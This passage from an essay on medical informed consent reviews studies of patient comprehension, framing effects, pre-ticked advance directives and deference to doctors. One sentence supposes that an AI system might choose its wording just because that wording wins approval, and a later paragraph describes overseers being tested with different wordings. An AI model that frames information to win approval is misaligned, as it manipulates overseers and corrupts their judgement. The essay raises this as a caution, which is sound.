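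Agreeing and feeling informed may also go together for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* compared men who joined a trial of surgery versus radiotherapy for prostate cancer with men who declined. Those who declined rated their own understanding lower on every item, and significantly lower on four. Perhaps men who felt unsure were more likely to decline, or perhaps men who had agreed preferred to think they had known what they were doing.

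More troublingly, patients in the chemotherapy study who rated their doctors' communication highly were more likely to have inaccurate beliefs about cure. Weeks and colleagues asked patients how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things understandably, gave as much information as they wanted, encouraged questions and treated them with respect. Among patients with bowel cancer, 85 per cent of those who gave their doctors a perfect score had inaccurate beliefs, compared with 72 per cent of those who gave the lowest scores. For lung cancer the figures were 74 and 61 per cent. After adjustment for other factors, patients who gave a perfect score had 1.9 times the odds of an inaccurate belief.

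This doesn't prove that good communication misleads people, because patients who expect a cure may feel warmer towards the doctor treating them. But patients may also prefer doctors who sound hopeful, and Weeks and colleagues warn that doctors who correct the mistaken expectation may become less popular. A hospital that rewarded doctors for high communication scores could therefore favour those whose patients were most often wrong. Anyone who judges explanations by asking listeners whether they liked them runs the same risk.

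### What the tests measure

All these percentages depend on what the studies asked. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, reviewed 148 studies that set out to measure understanding. Some measured knowledge, while others measured recall, perceptions or satisfaction. These results aren't interchangeable, because participants' satisfaction doesn't show how much they understood.

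Guessing inflates scores on closed questions. Suppose 60 per cent of participants know that they can withdraw, and the rest guess. On a true-or-false question, half of the guessers will be right, so 80 per cent will appear to know. With four possible answers, 70 per cent will. If participants have to explain the point in their own words, the figure should be closer to 60. Consistent with this, Tam and colleagues found that participants who faced open questions did worse on their study's purpose, its voluntary nature, the freedom to withdraw and naming a risk.

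Most tests also fail to separate memory from understanding. Of the 14 questionnaire studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, only one let participants look at the consent form while answering. Some researchers tested participants within an hour of the consent conversation, while one team tested them between two months and five years later. A woman who carefully weighed a risk of infection in March still made an informed decision, even if she has forgotten the risk by December. A man may also remember being told that "a computer will decide", and repeat it, without realising that his doctor will have no say.

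For a single operation, the patient needs to understand the treatment when she decides. Memory matters more when treatment lasts for months, because she can withdraw at any time and needs to know what she would be withdrawing from. Most of the chemotherapy patients could still have reconsidered, so their results are harder to dismiss as forgetting.

Good tests exist, but researchers seldom use them. Faisal and colleagues judged only three to have strong evidence of reliability and validity, and each has drawbacks. One takes 22 minutes with a trained interviewer, and its developers tested it mainly on people with little schooling in a single country. Another was tested only on scripted videos with actors. The third requires a researcher to spend 56 minutes scoring a recording or transcript of the consent conversation. The most widely used questionnaire takes about seven minutes but has much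 weaker evidence of reliability and validity.

The 56-minute method is worth the effort for some purposes because it scores the information the recruiter provided separately from the understanding the participant showed. The chemotherapy and angioplasty studies didn't separate the two, so nobody can tell whether the doctor failed to explain or the patient failed to understand. A hospital would want to know which, because it would train doctors in the first case and might have to change its explanations in the second.

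Even a perfect test would leave open how much understanding is enough. Tănase and colleagues admit that their questionnaire has no validated pass mark, and there is no accepted one for consent in general. A single pass mark may not even make sense. Suppose a cancer patient answers nine questions out of ten correctly, on side effects, appointments, costs and so on, but thinks that the drug will probably cure her. She scores 90 per cent and lacks the fact on which her decision depends. Another patient scores 60 per cent because he has forgotten the names of several rare side effects that would not have changed his mind. The second patient is better informed in the sense that matters. (Whether either of them needs to understand these facts for consent to be valid is the separate question on which Sreenivasan and his critics disagree.)

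A more useful standard might borrow the law's idea of a material risk. Patients would need to understand the facts that would probably change their decision if they got them wrong. But someone has to find out which facts those are for each patient, and that takes the kind of conversation Katz wanted.

### What improves comprehension

Between 2008 and 2018, researchers tested at least 60 ways of improving patients' comprehension before medical and surgical procedures, comparing them with the hospital's usual consent process in 52 controlled trials. Methods that required patients to take an active part succeeded most often. Interactive programs on a computer, tablet or phone improved comprehension in 11 of 13 tests, compared with 15 of 27 for videos and other audiovisual material and 6 of 14 for written material.

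Patients understood more in all three tests in which staff asked them, in conversation, to repeat what they had heard or answer questions about it, and then corrected their mistakes. The best-known form of this is teach-back, in which the patient explains the procedure in his own words. If he says that the surgeon will remove his gallbladder and that he will be home the same day, the doctor learns that he understands the operation but may be wrong about when he can go home. If the doctor just asks "Do you understand?", the patient will probably say yes even if he is mistaken.

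Success here means only that the difference was statistically significant, even if it was tiny. An American trial studied 575 patients who were about to have one of four operations, such as a hip replacement. Doctors asked some of them to repeat back the key information before signing. Those patients scored 71.4 per cent on a test, against 68.2 per cent for the others. That counts as a success, but the difference amounts to about one more correct answer in 30 questions.

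Researchers in Finland found a much larger effect among 100 patients awaiting surgery for a narrowed spinal canal. After the usual preparation, some patients took a knowledge test, received their corrected answers and discussed them with a nurse by telephone. When they arrived for surgery, they got 21.6 out of 27 questions right, compared with 15.4 for the other patients. Six months later the scores were still 20.3 and 14.6. Part of the gain may come from practice, because patients who have seen corrected answers have an advantage on a similar test, but remembering the corrections for six months is still a worthwhile result.

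The Finnish patients may have learned more because each was corrected individually on the points they had got wrong. The American doctors checked a fixed set of key points just as the patient was ready to sign. By then most patients have made up their minds, and a doctor with a full waiting room has little reason to reopen the discussion.

These conversations lengthened consultations by an average of 2.3, 2.6 and 21 minutes in the three trials. At two and a half minutes per patient, a doctor with 20 patients would need another 50 minutes of paid time a day.

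A program can do some of the teaching and checking without the doctor. In another American trial, 288 people waiting for a kidney transplant learned about organs from donors with a higher risk of infection. Some used a tablet application that asked questions after each chapter, gave extra information after a wrong answer and did not let them continue until they answered correctly. They spent an average of 47 minutes on it. Immediately afterwards they got 20.7 out of 31 questions right, compared with 13.9 for people who had only the usual education. On a later test the scores were 17.9 and 14.7, so the advantage had shrunk by about half.

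Of the tested tools, this application is probably the most similar to the language model that Allen and colleagues propose for the consent process. Both adapt to what the patient gets wrong, and both leave the doctor free to discuss the points that remain. But the application's designers could check its questions and explanations before any patient saw them. A language model composes a new answer each time, so a patient could pass its quiz and still have learned something false from it. A trial of such a model would have to test patients on questions the model had not written, and also check the accuracy of the model's answers.

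Simple writing can also improve understanding. In a trial with 100 people having cataract surgery, patients who received an information sheet written for seven-year-olds scored 10.8 out of 12, compared with 7.7 for those who had only the usual conversation. Patients given a sheet written for thirteen-year-olds scored 9.1, which was not a significant improvement, and those shown a 13-minute video scored 10.6. The trial had a high risk of bias, but it suggests that a very simple sheet could help where a video is too expensive. A short sheet about a single operation also avoids Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection that plain language adds length.

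Other written material did not improve scores or recall. Patients who received a leaflet on thyroid surgery scored 80 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for those who did not. Patients given a one-page leaflet on carpal tunnel surgery recalled 1.3 risks, compared with 1.5 without it. In both trials the control patients had already heard a careful, standardised explanation, so the leaflet may have had little to add.

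Research consent shows a slightly different pattern. Tam and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which better consent forms and longer discussions improved understanding, but multimedia did not. This can be reconciled with the surgical trials, because "multimedia" can mean a film that the patient merely watches, and passive videos did only moderately well before surgery too. Improving understanding seems to depend on whether anyone finds out what the patient has misunderstood.

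Decision aids go further than most consent material because they set out options and probabilities and also ask what the patient values. One trial gave 98 people considering a mechanical heart pump a paper aid that took about an hour to read and included stories from patients who had accepted the pump and from their families. A week later they answered 68 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 59 per cent for those who had standard education. After a month there was no significant difference, though this may not matter if the patient decides during the first week. Based on the interviews with angioplasty patients, Whittle and colleagues suggested decision aids for them as well, provided that clinics could overcome the practical barriers.

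None of the 52 trials had a low risk of bias, and 23 had a high risk. Patients and staff usually knew who was getting the new method, and many trials lost more than a tenth of their participants. Hospitals' usual consent processes also differed, so a method could look good only because the process it was compared with was poor. The ranking of methods is therefore more believable than any particular score.

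None of the fourteen trials that measured anxiety found that better information made patients more anxious. Twelve found no difference, and two found that better-informed patients were less anxious. These trials don't cover every frightening diagnosis, but they give no support to doctors who withhold information for fear of upsetting patients.

### Gaps that close and gaps that persist

Better explanation reliably helps patients understand facts that are new to them and don't conflict with what they already believe. For example, hardly anyone has a view about how often gallbladder surgery injures the bile duct before a doctor mentions it. If a patient hears the figure, gets it wrong on a quiz and hears it again, he will probably know it, at least until the operation.

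Facts that contradict an existing belief are harder for patients to understand. The woman with arthritis already has an idea of what doctors do, and randomisation doesn't fit it. The angioplasty patient already pictures a blocked pipe. A new fact may not displace the old idea, because patients can hold both. The American cancer patients knew they were in a study, but most did not see that its benefits were uncertain.

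Hope can also make disclosure harder to understand. A patient with incurable cancer has a strong reason to look for an exception in what the doctor says. When the doctor reports that the drug shrinks tumours in 30 per cent of patients, she may hear a 30 per cent chance of cure. Studies of comprehension cannot easily distinguish a failure to understand from an inability to accept the prognosis. Still, roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the patients in the chemotherapy study said that a cure was not at all likely, so some people can accept this and tell a stranger.

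Researchers know less about these harder gaps than they should, because they have mostly tested whether patients understand risks. Of the 52 trials, 44 measured understanding of a procedure's risks, but only 18 measured understanding of its benefits and 16 knowledge of the alternatives. The emphasis on risks is probably because doctors get sued for failing to mention them. But the patients in the angioplasty and chemotherapy studies were wrong about the benefits. A patient who could list every complication of angioplasty would pass most of the tests in this literature, even if he agreed to the procedure because he mistakenly thought it would save his life.

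We also have little evidence about the people who understand least. Patients with less education scored lower in 10 of the 19 trials that looked at education. Only four trials checked whether a method worked for people with poor health literacy (the ability to find and use medical information), and only one of those found a clear gain. The Irish, Finnish and American successes may not carry over to a rural clinic in Mali, where patients may doubt that they are allowed to say no.

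Teach-back could reveal the harder errors if doctors asked about benefits as well as risks. A cardiologist might ask a patient what he expects angioplasty to do for him, because asking him to list the complications would not reveal a mistaken belief about the benefits. If he says it will prevent a heart attack, she can correct him and ask again whether he wants it.

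## How presentation changes what patients choose, and whether they object later

Even after correcting a patient's mistakes, a doctor must choose how to present the facts. "Ninety in a hundred people survive this operation" and "ten in a hundred die" are both true, and a patient who hears either sentence can pass a test of whether he understood it. If he would agree after hearing the first but refuse after hearing the second, his decision depends partly on whoever chose the wording. Psychologists call this a framing effect, meaning a change in choice caused by describing the same facts differently.

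### Survivors and deaths

The best-known medical test of framing is *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982). The researchers asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation.

The choice was hard because surgery killed some people during treatment but left more alive after five years. Of 100 people who had surgery, 10 would die during treatment, 32 would have died by the end of the first year, and 66 by the end of the fifth. With radiation, the figures were 0, 23 and 78.

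McNeil and colleagues varied whether people read how many patients would live or how many would die, whether they read the chances at each point in time or the average life expectancy, and whether they knew the treatments' names. People in all three groups chose surgery more often when they read about survival, when they read life expectancies, and when they knew the treatments' names.

Describing results by survivors or by deaths changes only the wording, whereas naming the treatment tells people what it involves, and giving an average hides the early deaths. Wording alone still affected choices. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75 per cent of people in the original study chose surgery when they read about survivors, and 58 per cent when they read about deaths. If the wording moved nobody away from the treatment it favoured, 58 per cent would have chosen surgery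 either way and 25 per cent radiation either way. The remaining 17 per cent, about one person in six, would have chosen whichever treatment the wording favoured.

The physicians' answers are the most troubling for informed consent, because their choices shifted even though they already know what surgery and radiation involve. Better teaching probably wouldn't solve the problem. Physicians also choose the wording that patients hear. A surgeon who thinks of an operation in terms of how many patients survive may favour it partly for that reason, and then describe it to the patient in the same terms, without either of them noticing.

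Macchi and Zulato suspected that many people had misread the numbers. The 32 deaths by the end of the first year include the 10 during treatment, but a hurried reader may add them together. Adding all three figures gives impossible totals of 108 deaths per 100 surgery patients and 101 per 100 radiation patients, which makes surgery look worse in the long run as well as the short run. Readers are less likely to make this mistake with survival figures, because the 68 people alive after a year are obviously among the 90 who survived treatment.

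To test this, they first repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan. Eighty-one per cent of those who read about survivors chose surgery, compared with 20 per cent of those who read about deaths. Students of medicine and statistics were affected too. Some students complained that the numbers didn't add up. In a second experiment, some students read a version in which "22 more" would die by one year and "34 more" by five. The effect vanished, with 73 per cent choosing surgery after reading about survivors and 71 per cent after reading about deaths.

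A third experiment presented outcomes only as deaths. Among 430 Italians, 17 per cent of those who read the original wording chose surgery, compared with 69 per cent of those who read the "more" version. About half of the first group thought the numbers were wrong. Many who chose radiation said they wanted the best long-term result, which radiation didn't offer.

This is a persuasive explanation of the Milan results, though Macchi and Zulato admit that people may have invented their reasons afterwards. It probably explains less of the original study, where the shift was 17 percentage points rather than 61. Misplaced addition also can't explain why the names of the treatments mattered. But if it explains even part of the effect, some framing effects are misunderstandings that a doctor could fix by rewriting a sentence. A doctor who doesn't know about the problem would notice only that the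 patient calmly prefers radiation, and not the misunderstanding behind that preference.

### How large and how consistent the effects are

The evidence that describing outcomes as survival or mortality changes treatment choices is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, Van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues (2020) found three studies that compared these wordings and measured which treatment people chose. All three reported a shift. In one, people valued a more toxic but more effective treatment less when they read about deaths. But van de Water and colleagues rated all three studies, including the one from 1982, as low in quality.

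Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, was more sceptical in *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words*. It pooled 35 studies with 16,342 participants and concluded that framing may have little if any consistent effect on what people do. But most of the evidence on behaviour concerned a different kind of framing, such as telling people what they would gain from a screening test or lose by missing it. Only one study measured behaviour after describing the same outcome positively or negatively. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt that framing affects behaviour in every setting, but it hardly tests whether framing affects a choice between two operations.

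Surgery may be a special case. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer cites a review of 40 framing experiments in which people were more willing to have surgery when they read about the chance of survival rather than death, but framing had no such effect for medication or immunisation. He adds that there was no effect in real decisions. The reviewers, however, described the effect in real decisions and better studies as less convincing but still present.

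Giving a treatment's benefit as a proportion changes people's minds more reliably. Suppose 10 per cent of untreated people break a hip within three years, compared with 5 per cent of those who take a drug. A doctor can say that the drug cuts the risk by 50 per cent (the relative reduction), that it cuts the risk by 5 percentage points (the absolute reduction), or that 20 people must take it for one of them to avoid a fracture.

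Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, which also covers 35 studies, found that relative figures were more persuasive than absolute ones by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If people's ratings follow a bell curve, the average person shown the relative figure is more persuaded than about three-quarters of those shown the absolute one. Health professionals were no less susceptible than anyone else. None of the studies measured what people did afterwards.

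A doctor can greatly change how many patients refuse a treatment by choosing which accurate figure to give them. *What do we know about communicating risk?* describes patients with high blood pressure who heard about the benefits of treatment in different forms. Few would have refused it after hearing the relative reduction in risk, but 23 per cent would have refused after hearing the absolute reduction, 32 per cent after hearing how many people must take the drug for one to benefit, and 56 per cent after hearing their own chance of benefiting.

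The relative figure influences patients partly because it omits the absolute risk. A drug that halves a risk may reduce it from 10 in 100 to 5 in 100, or from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a patient who hears only "halves" can't tell which. Giving only the relative figure is therefore incomplete disclosure as well as a framing effect, and the remedy is to add the absolute figures. Van de Water and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more likely to endorse chemotherapy after seeing its relative benefit. When people saw the benefit in four formats together, the differences in their choices disappeared, but they found the information more confusing.

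### When a frame is also a hint

Gigerenzer (2015) argues in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* that people who hear the same facts in different words can reasonably make different choices, because speakers choose their words for a reason and listeners know it. Most writers on framing assume that the choices ought to be the same.

He describes an experiment with a full glass of water and an empty one. The experimenter asks someone to pour half of the water into the empty glass, and then to put the "half-empty" glass at the edge of the table. Both glasses now hold the same amount, but most people move the one that used to be full because they infer more from "half-empty" than its literal meaning.

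A patient may do the same when a doctor says that 90 per cent of people are alive five years after an operation. She can't tell from that figure alone whether to have the operation, because she also needs to know how many would be alive without it. But the doctor's choice of the word "alive" is a clue. In experiments that Gigerenzer cites, between 80 and 94 per cent of participants chose to describe the results of surgery in terms of survival when fewer patients survived without it. The patient may therefore be right to guess that this doctor thinks surgery helps.

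Sometimes the two descriptions give different information. Van de Water and colleagues include a trial about choosing between amputating a limb and saving it. Some participants read that a saved limb works less well than a healthy person's, while others read that it works better than an amputated one. More of the first group chose amputation. The researchers called this framing, but only the second description compares the two options the participants had.

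Gigerenzer is right that a shift in choice need not be an error, but his argument is a better defense of patients' reasoning than of their consent. In the 1982 experiment, the researchers chose the wording, so it carried no information about how good surgery was, and anyone who took it as a hint was misled, even if that was a sensible way to read it. In a clinic the hint may be real, but then the patient is following advice that nobody has stated openly and that she cannot easily question. Her consent partly reflects the doctor's opinion, so it is weaker evidence of what she values. The hint is also only as reliable as whoever gives it, and an AI system might choose its wording simply because that wording wins approval.

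His remedy is to say both that 90 per cent of patients are alive and that 10 per cent are dead. This is more honest than giving either figure alone and adds only one clause. But it does not necessarily reveal a neutral preference. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both figures leaned towards surgery, much like those who saw only survival. Researchers have not always found that giving both figures shifts choices in the same direction, so a doctor cannot simply treat the patient's answer as their true view.

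Gigerenzer also points to a review of hundreds of framing studies that found none in which the effect harmed anyone's health or lost them money, but a study of imaginary illnesses could hardly have found such harm. Forms that people sign give better evidence about real patients.

### Boxes already ticked

Ticking some of a form's boxes in advance can influence a patient, even if the wording stays the same. The ticked option is a default, which takes effect unless the patient changes it.

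Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, tested this on 132 people with incurable chest diseases, mostly lung cancer and other serious lung conditions. Each agreed to complete an advance directive, a document that tells doctors what treatment a patient wants if they later become too ill to say. The directives were real and valid under Pennsylvania law.

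All patients could ask doctors to extend their lives as far as possible or to concentrate on relieving pain and suffering, and could accept or refuse five treatments, such as a feeding tube. Each patient randomly received one of three forms. On one, the boxes for comfort care and against life-sustaining treatment were already marked with an X. On another, the marked boxes favoured extending life. The third had no boxes marked. To reject a marked option, patients crossed it out and put their initials next to another. A nurse told all of them that the type of form was assigned at random, and that they could choose whatever they liked and change their choices at any time.

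*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* later reported a larger trial of the same idea, in which 515 seriously ill patients at 20 Pennsylvania clinics agreed to take part. The table shows the percentage who chose comfort care in each trial.

| Trial and patients counted | Comfort ticked | Nothing ticked | Life extension ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, those who completed a form | 77 | 61 | 43 |
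| 2013, everyone given a form | 50 | 47 | 31 |
| 2020, those who completed a form | 63.5 | 49.5 | 37.5 |
| 2020, everyone in the analysis | 33.9 | 28.5 | 22.0 |

In the rows that count everyone, a missing form counts as not choosing comfort care. This guards against bias if different kinds of people returned each version of the form, but it makes the defaults' effect look smaller, because a default can't affect a form that nobody completes.

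Among patients who completed a form in the first trial, the defaults made a difference of 34 percentage points. As in the lung cancer experiment, this gives a rough idea of how many people had a firm view. If nobody reacted against the pre-ticked option, 43 per cent would have chosen comfort on any form, 23 per cent would not have chosen it on any form, and the other 34 per cent would have accepted whichever option was ticked. The last figure is 26 per cent in the 2020 trial. By this estimate, most of these patients knew what they wanted, but roughly a quarter to a third made a very personal decision according to which option a researcher had marked, and the completed forms don't show which patients they were.

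The form with nothing ticked is not quite neutral either, because in the 2013 trial it listed comfort care first, and people tend to pick the first option on a list. Fewer patients might have chosen comfort care on a neutral form.

Defaults also affected patients' choices in a very different setting. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, surveyed 179 people with advanced cancer at a hospital in Shandong, China. When comfort care was already ticked, 32.6 per cent chose it, compared with 16.3 per cent when it came first on the list without a tick. Patients knew that their answers would not affect their treatment, and each group had only about 45 people. Oddly, with nothing ticked, more patients chose life extension when it was not first on the list, which suggests how uncertain the percentages are.

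### What people do when they find out

If a form has led a patient into a choice he doesn't want, he should object when someone tells him about it. In the study by Halpern and colleagues, an investigator telephoned the 95 patients who had returned a completed directive, explained what defaults were and how the forms differed, read each patient's choices back, and asked whether he wanted to change anything.

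Only two patients wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a decision about care. One sent in a new form that named a different person to make decisions on his behalf but kept the same treatment choices. The other never completed a new form.

 

About ten of the patients who completed one of the two forms with a default already ticked seem to have chosen differently than they would have on the form with nothing ticked. Any of them who had held a firm preference all along could have said so during the telephone call.

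Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill people have no deep-seated preference about such care and are content for a form to guide them. They may be right, but the telephone call also had a default, because patients who said nothing kept their original choices. Changing those choices required a new directive, which Pennsylvania law required two witnesses or a notary to sign. Someone with advanced lung disease might well decide that a mild regret wasn't worth the trouble.

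In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) removed most of that obstacle. They asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers, averaging about 50 years old, to complete a hypothetical advance directive online. Some learned about the defaults before starting, and others only after finishing. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked, so keeping an answer took about as much effort as changing it.

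The defaults had no clear effect on people's overall goal, since more than three-quarters chose comfort whichever form they received. But the defaults did affect choices about particular treatments, such as dialysis. The table shows the percentage who chose the comfort option, averaged across five treatments.

| When people chose | Comfort ticked | Life extension ticked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
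| First form, no warning | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 |
| Second form, for those warned only after the first | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 |

A warning therefore removed some of the effect, but not all of it. (With a warning beforehand, the difference was statistically significant for the average and for dialysis, but not for the other four treatments separately.)

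This result is a problem for Gigerenzer's suggestion that people often read a default as a recommendation, which would make it reasonable to follow. Loewenstein and colleagues told people that others had received a form with the opposite boxes ticked, so the ticks could not have been advice. Perhaps people who had once accepted an option had already thought of reasons for it, or wanted to be consistent.

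Loewenstein and colleagues welcome this finding because it means a hospital could use defaults openly and they would still work. It is less welcome to anyone who wants to learn what patients think, because telling patients about an influence, though honest, doesn't undo it.

### Whether later approval exposes a bad decision

Two months after the telephone calls, Halpern and colleagues asked patients how satisfied they were with their end-of-life planning. All three groups averaged above 4.5 out of 5, with no significant differences between them.

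The defaults did not leave patients noticeably unhappy. But the forms had pushed similar people towards opposite decisions, and both groups were equally pleased. If people will approve of whichever decision they end up with, their approval can't show which decision was better.

The patients were also judging a plan, and most had not yet lived with its results. The 2020 trial followed patients for a median of 18 months and found no differences in their quality of life, where they died, how often they went into hospital or what their hospital care cost. The defaults apparently did no harm, but that may be because the forms made little difference to anyone's care. If so, the trial doesn't show whether the choices themselves were good.

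Satisfaction surveys may also miss patients who would have objected to the treatment they received. Of the 94 patients in the main analysis of the 2013 trial, 16 did not complete the satisfaction survey, and at least five of those 16 had died.

Psychiatrists face a harder version of this problem when they treat someone against his will and hope that he will later agree it was right. If a hospital does this to 100 people and contacts them all three months later, perhaps 60 will reply and 45 of those will approve. The hospital can then report that 75 per cent approved, but the true figure could be anywhere from 45 to 85 per cent, depending on the 40 who did not reply. People who are angry with a hospital have a good reason to ignore its letters, so the true figure is probably below 75 per cent.

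A psychiatric patient's approval of his treatment can still mean more than approval of a form. He has experienced the treatment, and if it restored his judgement, he may be better able to assess the decision now than he was at the time. But he never finds out what would have happened without it, and he may say he approves only because he thinks this will keep him out of hospital. The treatment also changed the mind he uses to judge it, which is a milder form of Byrnes's worry about a brainwashed person who is happy to have been brainwashed.

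### What a contented yes can show

If a patient learns how a form influenced him and still stands by his choice, he probably has no strong objection to it. That counts for something, and it may be enough for a decision that depends mainly on his values, because a person with no firm preference between two kinds of care loses little when a form sways him towards one.

A patient's later satisfaction with a choice is not enough to recover what the patient values. The singer with the throat tumour was supposed to reveal, by choosing an operation, whether life without her voice was worth more or less than about 0.83 of life with it. If she would choose the large operation when her surgeon talks about survivors and the small one when he talks about deaths, her choice implies a figure above 0.83 in the first case and below it in the second. She may be happy with either operation, but the surgeon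 still won't know which figure is right.

On a factual question, such as whether a beam will hold, contentment shows even less.

Objections are more informative than a lack of objections, because people have to overcome inertia to object. If 20 of Halpern's 95 patients had found witnesses and signed a new form, that would have been strong evidence that the defaults had misled them. In fact there were two enquiries and no changes, which is much weaker evidence that the defaults had not misled the patients.

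A developer could learn more by varying the presentation. Half of the overseers might read that a plan keeps 98 per cent of deliveries on time, and the other half that it makes 2 per cent late. If 90 per cent of the first half endorse the plan and 60 per cent of the second, then at least a third of the first half's endorsements (30 out of every 90) depend on the wording, and the developer should not count them as judgements about the plan. If 90 per cent endorse it either way, this difference in wording does not explain the endorsements, but the overseers could still share a mistaken belief, as most of the angioplasty patients did about heart attacks.

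## How far a patient's agreement repeats the doctor's recommendation

Doctors often recommend one of the options they describe, and a patient may accept it out of deference, meaning that she agrees only because an expert recommends it, without judging the reasons herself. She may understand every fact and have no objection to how the doctor presented them, but her agreement is still mainly evidence of what the doctor thinks.

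### Who wants the final say

In a representative survey of 2,765 American adults in 2002, 96 per cent wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinions, but 52 per cent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor, so at least 48 per cent wanted both. Forty-four per cent preferred to rely on the doctor for medical knowledge instead of looking for it themselves. Women, healthier people and people with more education were more likely to want an active role, while Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to want the doctor to decide. The preference for an active role increased with age until 45 and then declined.

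Estimates of how many patients want to leave decisions to their doctor vary widely with the question asked. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* (Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues, 2020) pooled four surveys of 7,169 men. Of these men, 62.2 per cent wanted a collaborative role, 32.4 per cent an active one and 5.5 per cent a passive one. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* cites a study of about 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions in which 69 per cent agreed that they preferred to leave decisions about their care to their doctor. The two studies covered different patients, but they also asked different questions. A man who wants to talk everything over and then do what his doctor advises could choose "collaborative" in the first study and agree with the statement in the second.

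Many patients seem to want to be informed and also to have the doctor guide the decision. *Shared decision making in surgery* describes people considering spine surgery who wanted detailed information about the operation but also wanted the surgeon to decide. Some breast cancer patients wanted guidance because they did not trust themselves to choose. They still felt that the surgeon's decision was partly theirs, because they had discussed it and could have refused.

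The same person may also want different roles for different problems. *Preferred problem solving and decision-making role in fertility treatment* reports on 246 women who had recently been through an unsuccessful cycle of IVF. For a decision about fertility treatment, 74 per cent wanted to share equally with the doctor and 2 per cent wanted to hand everything over. For chest pain, the figures were 7 and 41 per cent. The women knew a lot about IVF and had probably thought much less about heart problems.

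*Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that patients were more likely to prefer a passive role, and to say they had played the role they wanted, when researchers asked them after the decision. Some may have adjusted their preferences to fit what happened. Across the studies, an average of 60 per cent of patients had the role they wanted, and most of the others wanted more say.

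### Advice that changes the choice

A patient who wants to decide for herself may still follow a recommendation she would otherwise have rejected. Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions* (2002), using an online questionnaire in which 102 volunteers made decisions about hypothetical illnesses. In every case, one choice was obviously best for the patient's health. The doctor sometimes recommended it, sometimes recommended against it and sometimes gave no advice. The recommendations significantly affected the volunteers' decisions, and bad advice led them away from the choices they made without advice.

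This design has a rare advantage because the experimenters knew which advice was wrong. But the volunteers risked nothing by following it. They may also have assumed that the doctor knew something the questionnaire left out, which would make following the advice more reasonable than it seems.

Another experiment involved 102 hospital patients with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis. Each chose between two imaginary drugs and then read a made-up recommendation for the other one. About 48 per cent of those with schizophrenia and 26 per cent of those with multiple sclerosis switched to it. Those who switched were less satisfied with their decision than those who did not. Patients whose advance directives came with boxes already ticked showed no such regret, perhaps because nobody had first asked them what they wanted.

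Guidance on shared decision-making tells doctors to hold back their advice until the patient has formed a view. Hamann, Kissling and Mendel (2016), in *Does it matter whether physicians' recommendations are given early or late*, tested whether this protects patients' preferences. They asked 208 German inpatients, nearly all with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, to choose between two imaginary drugs that worked equally well but had different side effects. With no advice, 42 per cent chose drug A. When a recommendation for drug A came with the descriptions, 51 per cent chose it, a difference that could be due to chance. When patients chose first and then read the recommendation, 71 per cent ended up with drug A, including 27 of the 47 who had first chosen drug B.

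Hamann and colleagues had expected early advice to have the larger effect, and they can only guess why it did not. Perhaps people give most weight to whatever they hear last, or perhaps advice has more authority when it follows a discussion of the patient's own view. Patients may also take late advice as a correction of that view. Stating a view first did not make these patients stick to it, but it did let the researchers see that 27 people gave up their first choice. They cannot tell who in the early-advice group would have chosen differently without the advice.

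### What men with prostate cancer wanted and what they got

Men with early prostate cancer can choose surgery, radiation, or active surveillance, which means regular tests and treatment only if the cancer seems to be progressing. Surgery and radiation can cause erectile and urinary problems, while surveillance requires a man to live with an untreated cancer. Both advice and values therefore matter in the decision.

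In *Predictors of Patient Preferences and Treatment Choices for Localized Prostate Cancer*, Sommers, Beard and colleagues (2008) measured a value very similar to the one the singer with the throat tumour placed on life without her voice. They asked 167 men at four Boston-area clinics to imagine having ten years to live, in excellent health except for one problem such as incontinence, and to say how many of those years they would give up to be rid of it. A man who would give up a year and a half values life with incontinence at 0.85 of life without it.

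The men's answers made sense. For instance, more sexually active men placed a lower value on life with erectile dysfunction. But the answers barely predicted which treatment the men chose. Sommers and colleagues tested 24 links between these values and the men's choices, and only one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. The best predictor was the kind of specialist a man was seeing when he joined the study. Men seeing a urologist were 67 percentage points more likely to choose surgery than men seeing a radiation oncologist, after adjustment for age, tumour risk and other factors. Only 19 per cent of the men named their doctor's advice as the most important factor in their decision.

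Some of that gap must come from men who already wanted surgery and so went to a surgeon. Sommers and colleagues cannot rule out that this explains the whole gap, though they suspect that specialists' bias towards their own field also contributes. Values also had some effect when the question was simpler. Men who said that avoiding side effects mattered most were 23 percentage points less likely to choose surgery than men who put their doctor's advice first. The question about giving up years of life may have been a poor measure of what the men cared about.

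In *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017) studied patients who all saw urologists, which avoided the problem of who sees which specialist. They recorded consultations at four American veterans' hospitals. Before the consultation, each man received a decision aid and said which treatments he would consider. The table covers the 211 men whose treatment they could classify.

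| Urologist's recommendation | Men | Had surgery or radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery or radiation | 118 | 97 (82%) |
| Neither option favoured | 56 | 14 (25%) |
| Surveillance | 37 | 2 (5%) |

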